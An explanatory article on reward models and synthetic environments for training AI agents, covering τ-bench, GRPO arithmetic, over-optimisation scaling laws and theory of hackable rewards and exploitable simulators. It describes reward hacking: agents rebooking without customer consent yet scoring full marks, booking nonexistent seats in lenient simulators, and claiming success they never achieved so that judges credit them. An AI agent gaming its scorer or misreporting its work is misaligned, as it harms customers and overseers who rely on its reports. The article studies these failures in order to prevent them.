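# Reward models for AI agents trained in synthetic environments

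## Agents, reward models and synthetic environments

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by having it attempt a task many times, grading the attempts, and adjusting the agent so that behavior that earned higher grades becomes more likely. The agent is now usually a large language model that can also act, for example by filling in web forms, querying databases, running commands or steering a robot. Practicing on live websites and with paying customers is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers increasingly build a *synthetic environment*, which is any generated substitute for the real one. The grades are often artificial too, and may come from a *reward model*, a model trained or prompted to score what the agent did.

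Developers want *real success*, which is success measured in the environment where the agent will work. Training increases a *proxy reward*, a score used in place of real success. An agent can gain proxy reward because it got better at the job, or because a fault in the synthetic environment or the scorer raises its score.

### One booking change, start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Agents have six tools that change the database and seven that do not. The benchmark was designed to test agents, but its simulated customer and automatic score provide most of the parts of a training loop. In one task, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket.

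The agent starts from an *observation*, which consists of the airline's rulebook, a list of tools and the customer's opening message. (The rulebook is called the "policy" in the benchmark, but in reinforcement learning the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, here the language model being trained.) The agent then picks an *action*, either a message to the customer or a tool call. If it asks for the reservation number, a second language model writes the customer's answer, following instructions the agent can't see. If it calls the lookup tool, the database returns a record. Either response becomes the next observation, and the cycle repeats, for at most 30 actions in Yao and colleagues' tests.

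The rulebook forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but the tool that changes flights does not check the ticket type. A good agent therefore declines the change and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one if the cancellation rules allow it, as they do for a booking less than 24 hours old. The agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes the database. When the customer has nothing more to ask, the customer model writes a stop marker and the attempt ends. The *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt, including its observations, actions and final result.

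The benchmark then scores the attempt as r = r_action × r_output. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome that an annotator prepared. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, which a program checks by looking for exact strings. Each factor is otherwise 0, so an attempt scores either 1 or 0. In training, an algorithm would then adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the next round would begin with a slightly different policy. *MUA-RL* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train agents to deal with users over many turns, includes this benchmark among its tests.

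### The Markov decision process

The standard description of such a loop is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step is also given a number for how good it was.

In symbols, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, write the process as (S, A, T, R, γ, ρ₀). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, task instruction included. The policy π_θ(a | s) gives the probability of each action, θ being the model's parameters. Training looks for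 the θ that maximises the expected total

J(θ) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The airline agent cannot observe the whole state, so its task is a *partially observable* process, and it has to choose its actions based on the conversation so far. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the hidden state of these tasks into a snapshot of the database and the customer's context, such as identity and the preferences revealed up to that point. Tool calls on the database have a deterministic effect, but the customer model samples its replies, so the same first message can lead to quite different conversations.

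In the airline task, R is zero until the last step. A score for the finished attempt is called an *outcome reward*, while a *step reward* scores each action along the way. A synthetic environment replaces T with an approximation, and a reward model or checking rule does the same for R.

### Why developers use substitutes

Chen and colleagues list the obstacles to training in real environments. Attempts take many steps, and each step requires computation. Few ready-made tasks exist, and confirming that a new one is feasible takes human expertise. Web pages change between visits, which makes feedback noisy or wrong. Some actions, such as deleting an item on a real website, are irreversible, and most environments can't be reliably reset. Many test environments also depend on heavy software, which makes large batches laborious to run.

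Resets are very important because a common training method compares several attempts from the same starting point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced this method, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question. Doing the same at a real airline would require 64 identical customers with identical tickets. Simulated attempts also cost money. On the retail half of their benchmark, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer per attempt, so 64 attempts at one task would have cost about $39 at 2024 prices.

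A live booking site also has no way to check whether the customer ended up with the right flight. In a synthetic environment, whoever generates a task can specify its correct outcome at the same time.

### Three kinds of synthetic environment

Synthetic environments differ in how they compute the next state. In some, a language model writes the responses. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives a model the tool descriptions, the history so far, a reference trajectory and the expected response format, and the model generates a plausible tool response. This works in domains for which nobody has programmed an environment. However, because there is no underlying table of flights, for example, nothing ensures that the number of free seats at turn nine is consistent with the number at turn three.

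A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what an environment does after an action, and a language model can serve as one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, reports single-step accuracy of about 99% in small, structured text worlds. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 74% of thirty-step attempts would be free of errors. The survey also describes how a simulator's responses depart from those of any real environment once the agent explores states that were not in the simulator's training data. This difference between the states in training and those met in use is called *distribution shift*.

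Other world models predict video frames or a compact numerical state instead of text. They suit robots and games, where the next observation is a camera image or a set of joint positions, and a written description would leave out too much detail.

Another kind of environment is software written to stand in for a service, with a real database behind it. The imitation airline's tools are ordinary Python functions, and the same call on the same data always has the same effect. Li and colleagues say that code is exactly reproducible and that developers can inspect its transitions, but that each environment must be built separately and only where somebody can state the rules. One attempt may combine several kinds of simulation. The imitation airline runs on code and its customer on a language model, so the accuracy of each has to be judged separately.

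The word "real" can also be misleading. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, the real environment is a benchmark's testbed, which is itself a simulation. If an agent trained on model-written responses then does well on the airline benchmark, it has succeeded in a stricter simulation than the one it trained in, but it has not been tested with actual travellers.

### Four sources of reward

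The airline score applies a fixed rule to the final state. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't check anything the rule's author left out. The current version of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the same rule. Under this rule, the database must match the result of replaying the reference actions on a fresh copy, and the agent must have told the customer the required facts. A language model also grades compliance with the rulebook, but that grade has zero weight.

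A trained reward model is a network that learns from examples how to assign scores. For the booking agent, the examples might be old conversations labelled as handled well or badly. The model can grade cases for which nobody has prepared a correct outcome, but its labels and the range of behaviour in its training data limit how well it does so. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and describes a training variant that keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of historical data.

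A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the trajectory with grading instructions and returns a verdict, and it needs no training data. Finally, the world model can predict the reward, as in the DreamGym system of Chen and colleagues, where one model produces both the next state and the score. If the model wrongly predicts that a booking was confirmed, the booking can then count as a success, because there is no separate database to check the prediction against.

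Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it. Checkers of the same general kind can therefore err in different directions. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no *false positives* (failures marked as successes), but unit tests for code, which are also fixed rules, tend to let wrong programs through. A language-model verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the same mathematics problems, while a trained reward model in another test had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. The airline rule tests the end state and the required facts, so one should expect it to be lenient about conduct along the way.

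### Transition error and reward error

Suppose a language model writes the tool responses, and the agent tries to book a flight with no seats left. The airline's system would return an error, but the language model has no seat table to check and writes a confirmation. This is a *transition error*, which occurs when the synthetic environment responds to an action differently from the real one.

Now suppose every tool response is correct, but the agent cancels and rebooks without asking the customer to confirm. The database still ends in the correct state, so the attempt scores 1. This is a *reward error*, because the trajectory was scored wrongly even though the environment's responses were correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this with a retail example, in which a return is issued without confirmation, and say their score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful episode.

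The two problems need different fixes. More realistic tools would not fix the skipped confirmation, and a better judge of conduct may still fail to detect the imaginary seat, because the trajectory contains a confirmation for it that looks valid.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose a finer division, borrowed from robotics. They define the gap of a policy π as

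G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same performance measure taken in simulation and in reality. They trace the gap to four elements of the decision process. At the airline, an *observation* gap opens when simulated customers write tidy English and real ones do not. An *action* gap opens when the real system offers two tools with the same name. Timeouts and half-finished responses that the simulation never produced make a *transition* gap. A *reward* gap, in their examples, comes from costs that the training score omitted, such as delay or usage fees.

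The formula has a blind spot for present purposes. Because it applies the same measure on both sides, a flaw in the measure can cancel out. An agent that never asks for confirmation could score 1 in simulation and, under the same database rule, 1 at the real airline. The gap would be zero and the customers would still be angry. It helps to add a middle term. Let P_s be the average proxy reward in the synthetic environment, Q_s the average that a faultless scorer would have given to the same attempts, and Q_r real success. Then

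P_s − Q_r = (P_s − Q_s) + (Q_s − Q_r)

The first bracket is reward error, and the second covers all differences between the environments, including transition error. If a policy scores 80% in training, would have scored 70% with a perfect scorer, and succeeds 55% of the time in reality, then the scorer accounts for 10 points of the 25-point gap and the simulation accounts for 15. In practice, Q_s is the hardest number to get because someone has to regrade the simulated attempts carefully.

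*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness under the four-part scheme by running 21 models on 199 single-turn tool-use tasks, disturbed in 22 ways. Disturbed observations lowered accuracy by less than 5%, disturbed transitions by roughly 30%, and disturbed "reward" by roughly 40%. These figures depend heavily on which disturbances were chosen. The observation tests used typos and paraphrases, whereas Liu and colleagues cite error rates that rise when the language changes from English to Chinese, from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. In the transition tests, the first tool call always failed, a failure rate no live service would sustain for long. The "reward" tests attached misleading descriptions or speed and cost labels to the tools. A deterministic program scored the attempts, so the 40% drop is not evidence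 of how often reward models misjudge an attempt.

### GRPO, and what one false positive does

The method from *DeepSeekMath* is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, scores each one, and asks only how each compares with the others. For attempt i with score r_i, the *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

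A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. To keep the change small, the method limits how much shifting a probability can improve the training objective in a single update, and adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model.

If four attempts at the basic economy task have recorded scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. But if the fourth attempt is the one that skipped the confirmation, a faultless scorer would have given 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43.

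| Attempt | What the agent did | Recorded score | Advantage | Correct score | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained the rule, got a yes, cancelled and rebooked | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Changed the basic economy flight directly | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Declined and offered no alternative | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Cancelled and rebooked without asking | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

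The false positive causes training to reinforce attempt 4 instead of discouraging it. It also reduces the reinforcement for attempt 1 by over two fifths. Attempts 1 and 4 now receive the same advantage, so nothing in this group favours asking the customer first. If asking sometimes sidetracks the conversation, skipping the question may even score better on average.

With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the careful flight search in attempt 4 gets the same credit as the missing question. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step rewards, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. This can assign credit more precisely, but it requires many more judgments from the scorer.

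Scoring errors do more harm on harder tasks. Suppose all four attempts fail but the scorer marks one as a success. Correct scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 would give every attempt an advantage of zero, so the reward would not change the policy. The recorded scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 give the false positive an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so the policy's only training signal from the task is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias by enlarging advantages in groups where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails.

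Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. An isolated false positive does limited damage because the next group will probably not repeat it. But a verifier fault that rewards a certain behaviour every time can lead to *over-optimisation*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while real success stalls or falls.

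## Why training finds the errors in a reward or a simulator

Suppose an airline is choosing between two policies. Policy A succeeds on 70% of tasks and policy B on 20%. The scorer recognises every success, but it also marks some failures as successes. If it credits the same share f of each policy's failures, A scores 0.7 + 0.3f and B scores 0.2 + 0.8f. The difference is 0.5(1 − f), so A stays ahead for every f below 1. Even a poor scorer that credits half of all failures gives A 85% and B 60%, so the airline still gets the better policy by picking the higher score. The ranking also holds if the scorer rejects the same share m of each policy's successes, as long as f + m is below 1. A policy with real success rate p then scores f + (1 − f − m)p, which rises with p.

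The share of failures that the scorer credits may instead depend on the policy. If the scorer credits 10% of A's failures, A scores 0.73, and B scores higher if the scorer credits more than about 66% of B's failures. This could easily happen if the two policies fail in different ways. A might fail by giving up, which leaves the database visibly unchanged, while B might book nonexistent seats in a simulator that confirms every booking. The fault would then be in the simulator instead of the scorer, but the arithmetic is the same.

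Errors that depend on the policy can reverse a ranking. Policy A fails 30% of its attempts and the scorer wrongly credits 10% of those failures, so A scores 0.73 and the scorer is 97% accurate on A's attempts. Policy B fails 80% of its attempts, but if the scorer credits 90% of those failures, B scores 0.92. The scorer is then only 28% accurate on B's attempts, which checking it on A's attempts would not reveal.

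Training makes this choice gradually. Take a policy that behaves like A on most attempts and like B on the rest:

| Share of B-like attempts | Score | Real success | Attempts scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 70% | 97% |
| 2% | 73.4% | 69% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 92% | 20% | 28% |

B-like attempts score higher on average than the others in their group, so GRPO makes them more common, even if the agent doesn't notice the fault or intend to use it. But GRPO can only reinforce what the policy has sampled, so the agent has to produce a B-like attempt occasionally. In the top row there is nothing to reinforce, and the policy could stay there indefinitely.

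### Over-optimisation curves

Plotting real success against the score requires correct grades, and human grades are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as correct. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs of responses to text prompts. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

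They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, here with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. For both they measured how far the output had moved from the initial policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the outputs that the new policy produces. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, and the gold score R counted from its starting level, the fitted curves were

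R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

with α and β fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. The proxy score keeps climbing in the meantime. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the extension was a genuine prediction.

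Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty, like the one in GRPO, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

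They also offer an explanation for the two coefficients. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half the gain is real, so the gold score still rises whenever the proxy does, as it did when the scorer credited the same share of each policy's failures. This can't explain a falling gold score, which Gao and colleagues mainly attribute to distribution shift. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. On this account, β reflects errors that grow as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues calculate, but did not test, that retraining the reward model on fresh labels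 at k evenly spaced points would add βd·log k to the final gold score, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up.

Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments of which response was better replaced the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

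Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further movement cannot raise this ceiling and the policy risks over-optimising. Data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts it by about 37%.

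Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, and a line in log M explained 99.0%, so these results hardly distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels were noise-free. The tests only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and Aouad and colleagues say the next things to test are policy training and human preferences.

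All of this evidence concerns single responses to prompts. Only the human judges were simulated, so the curves describe reward error, not transition error. Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might break down once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they did not expect of the models they used.

### Reward functions that rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect proxy can ever be safe to optimise. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

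J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected discounted totals under the two functions. Policies A and B are such a pair. Ties don't count, so a proxy may overlook a difference between two policies as long as it never reverses one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher is worth less to the owner. A small change in the rooms' values can make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom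 scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone scores 1 and is worth 3.

Whether a safe proxy exists depends on which policies are considered. A set of policies contains an *open set* if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same total. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the problem, because both sets still contain open sets.

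For a finite set of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, the result is more encouraging. For any true reward, there is some proxy that ranks the policies differently, still distinguishes between some of them, and never reverses the true order. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total is linear in the reward:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a)

where F^π(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Start with the true reward and change it gradually towards one that reverses some pair of policies. Before any pair can swap places, it has to tie. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that has lost a distinction but reversed nothing.

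### Simulators that rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks the same question about simulators. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, T for the real environment and T′ for the simulator. They are *exploitable* if some pair of policies satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

so that the policy that does better in reality does worse in the simulator.

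The main theorem covers any policy set that contains an open set. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares the gradients of the real and simulated values, which are the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each value fastest. If some direction raises the real value and lowers the simulated one, a small step forward and a small step back give two policies whose order by real value is the reverse of their order by simulated value. Avoiding this requires the two gradients to point in the same direction everywhere in the open set. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so this agreement extends to the entire policy space, and the two rankings are identical.

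The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that observes the full state. Even under those assumptions, language models don't quite fit the condition on policy sets. The number of possible conversations far exceeds the number of parameters, so adjusting one parameter shifts the action probabilities in many states at once, and the set of policies that a network can represent contains no open subset. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues show that the result holds for some infinite sets without an open subset and fails for others. However, the gradient step in the proof still works with gradients taken over the network's parameters. Wherever the gradients of the real and simulated values differ even slightly in direction, some small change to the parameters raises one value and lowers the other.

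Training does not necessarily make that change. It follows the simulated gradient, and real success falls only if that gradient points more than 90 degrees away from the real one. At an angle of 10 degrees, some nearby pairs of policies rank in the opposite order in the simulator and in reality, but a small training step still achieves about 98% of the real improvement of an equally large step in the best direction.

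Skalse and colleagues similarly write that a reward's hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts reversals in both directions, including policies with low proxy reward and high real success, which training would probably never reach. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who wrote faulty proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

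The guarantee for finite policy sets does not carry over to simulators. The proof for rewards moves gradually from one reward function towards its opposite, and everything in between is also a valid reward function. The same proof does not work for a transition model, because its probabilities cannot be negative and a policy's value does not depend on them linearly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a case with two states, each with one right action that pays 1 and one wrong action that pays 0. Of the three policies in the set, one is always right, one is always wrong, and one takes the same action everywhere, which is right in one state and wrong in the other. Attempts start in each state half the time, so under any dynamics the policy that is always right ranks first, the constant one second and the one that is always wrong last. The guarantee would require a simulator that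 changes this ranking without reversing any two policies, but no simulator changes it.

The guarantee therefore fails here for a harmless reason, since no simulator could mislead anyone about these three policies. This example does not fully support the paper's remark that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets". The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a safe but imperfect simulator for a finite set. A developer with ten checkpoints can sometimes avoid the question by testing all ten in the real environment.

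### Turning a simulator fault into a reward fault

Any reversal caused by a simulator can also be produced by a faulty reward in the real environment. Suppose policy π is better in reality but π′ scores higher in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a new reward from the difference between their real visit counts:

R′ = F^π′ − F^π

R′ rewards whatever π′ does more often than π and penalizes whatever it does less often. Under R′, π′ outscores π by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive. In the airline example, a simulator that confirms bookings on full flights can rank a careless agent above a careful one. A reward for attempting such bookings could produce the same wrong ranking on the real system. The construction reproduces the reversal for one chosen pair of policies, but R′ may rank other policies differently than the simulator does.

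Some reward errors, however, have no counterpart among transition errors. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point for every message to the customer, the faulty one gives 1 point for every database lookup, and the only two policies are one that always sends messages and one that always looks things up. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. No simulator could cause that reversal, because under the true reward neither policy's total depends on how the environment responds.

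### How far ahead a simulator can be trusted

A reversal may be too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a pair of transition models as *ε-exploitable* if policy π beats policy π′ by more than ε in one model while π′ beats π by more than ε in the other. With a larger ε, larger disagreements don't count as exploitable. How large the disagreements can get depends on how errors build up over an attempt.

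The classic result on that build-up is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Let every step pay between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count under the discount factor γ. Let r be the largest error in the reward for any step. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's real and simulated value by

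r·h + γ·δ·h²

The effect of reward error grows linearly with the horizon, and the effect of transition error grows with the square of the horizon. At a horizon of 10 and an error of 1% in each, the reward term is 0.1 and the transition term is 0.9, out of a possible total reward of 10.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the old bound is far too pessimistic over long horizons. It lets the simulator misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, until the misplaced total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the part that the real and simulated distributions still have in common. At least a fraction 1 − δ of that part survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. This gives the bound

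h − (1 − r) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

and they construct an example that reaches it exactly. With a horizon of 100, perfect rewards and δ = 1%, the old bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no information. The new one is about 50. Lobel and Parr also note that a policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound. So even where reversals are unavoidable, a sufficiently accurate simulator limits what they can cost.

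*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the new bound to calculate a *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which ε-exploitation is impossible for any set of policies:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. With an effective horizon of up to 11 steps, no policy can beat another by more than 1 point in the simulator and lose to it by more than 1 point in reality, where the largest possible total is 11. Making the simulator ten times as accurate extends the horizon only to about 33, because H grows roughly with the square root of 1/δ. A horizon of 30 with the same tolerance requires a δ of about 0.12%.

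The overlap argument also applies to tasks that give a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, like the airline's, though the calculation is different. With δ = 1%, simulated and real runs still share at least 74% of their probability after 30 steps, so their success rates can differ by at most 26 percentage points. Policy B's score in the opening example was 72 points too high, and a simulator this accurate could not have caused an error that large.

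δ describes the worst state and action, but published accuracy figures are usually averages, so the 99% single-step accuracy that Li and colleagues report for small text worlds does not establish that δ is 1%. A language model without a seat table might get 99% of tool responses right and still confirm every booking on a full flight. For that action δ is close to 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps in the example above. An average over A's attempts would hide this error for the same reason that the 97% did, since A rarely tries to book a full flight. Some training methods therefore apply a pessimistic penalty wherever the simulator is uncertain.

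The worst case can also greatly overstate the actual reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its bound with measured reversals in an environment with three states and an effective horizon of 10. One simulator with δ = 0.14 caused no reversal, although the bound allowed one of up to 5.58 points. Two others came from a search through random transition models. The one with δ = 0.81 had a bound of 8.79 and a largest actual reversal of 0.66, while the one with δ = 0.64 had a bound of 8.52 and a largest actual reversal of 4.35. The simulator with the smaller worst-case error therefore produced the larger reversal.

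## What trajectory reward models learn and which failures they credit

Tests that use only responses from the agent's intended environment show how much reward error to expect before a simulator adds its own errors.

Scoring the airline agent takes several abilities. The scorer has to recognise whether the agent has completed the customer's request. To give step rewards, it also has to judge progress, such as whether looking up a reservation brought the agent closer to the goal. And if the agent writes that the flight is booked when the booking call returned an error, the scorer has to notice that there is no booking. A scorer can be good at one of these and poor at another, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

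### Recognising a finished task

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared automatic scorers with expert labels on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks, which use live websites, the business platform ServiceNow, and working copies of online shops and forums. Six experts recorded whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. Two experts who labelled the same batch agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

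Lù and colleagues then tested 12 language-model judges. *Precision* is the share of credited attempts that succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful attempts that the judge credited. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The benchmarks' own fixed rules had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

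For WebArena, the benchmark with the copied shop and forum, the published percentages convert back into counts:

| 310 WebArena attempts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Failures credited (of 191) | 45 (24%) | 17 (9%) |
| Successes missed (of 119) | 13 (11%) | 55 (46%) |

Both scorers also ranked two of the agents in the wrong order. Experts judged that the GPT-4o agent solved 33 of 78 WebArena tasks and the Qwen agent 26. The counts were 39 and 41 under the judge, and 20 and 23 under the rules. The Qwen agent's lead was only two or three tasks, but the judge overcounted the GPT-4o agent's successes by 6 and the Qwen agent's by 15, and neither agent had trained against it. A scorer's errors can therefore differ between policies before training starts to select for them.

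### Why precision matters more than accuracy in training

The judge agreed with the experts on 81% of these 310 attempts, and the rules agreed with them on 77%. The rules could still be the better training reward. One simple method is to fine-tune the policy on the attempts that a scorer credits, and 30% of those examples would be failures if the judge were the scorer, compared with 21% for the rules.

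In GRPO, the difference is larger on tasks that the policy can't yet do. If errors were independent, a group of eight failed attempts would contain at least one credited failure 88% of the time with the judge and 53% of the time with the rules. Whenever some but not all of the eight get credit, the update reinforces failures. (In practice errors probably cluster on particular tasks, which would leave more groups clean but make the faulty ones more consistent.)

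Missed successes can also harm training. If the scorer rejects a successful attempt but credits another in its group, the rejected attempt gets a negative advantage. The rule about the national park would teach the agent to answer with a bare name, which does little damage. But a rule that recognised only one of two valid ways to complete a purchase would teach the agent to avoid the other.

Accuracy can also rise while precision falls. A judge that credits 80% of successes and 10% of failures has a precision of 89% and an accuracy of 85% if half of all attempts succeed. If only a tenth succeed, as may happen early in training on hard tasks, its accuracy rises to 89% but its precision drops to 47%. Precision figures from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. With the error rates in the table above, the GPT-4o judge would have a precision of about 79% on a set with equal numbers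 of successes and failures.

### Claimed results that the agent never produced

Lù and colleagues read the attempts that a GPT-4o judge had scored wrongly and found that the judge often repeated the agent's account. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the attempt. Another agent, told to buy a box of cereal, stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge described a completed purchase. The input to these judges includes the agent's reasoning, so a policy in training could raise its score by writing more confident summaries.

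The judges did even worse at noticing side effects, such as buying items that the user never requested. When GPT-4o mini, a smaller judge, flagged a side effect, it was wrong more than nine times in ten, whether it received screenshots, page outlines, both or neither.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a system that tries to fix the judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge first uses a generic prompt to grade attempts whose real outcome is known. A language model then reads the attempts the judge misgraded, along with the correct labels, and proposes a new rubric. The system keeps the rubric that agrees best with a separate validation set. At test time the judge sees only the rubric and the attempt. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and judge.

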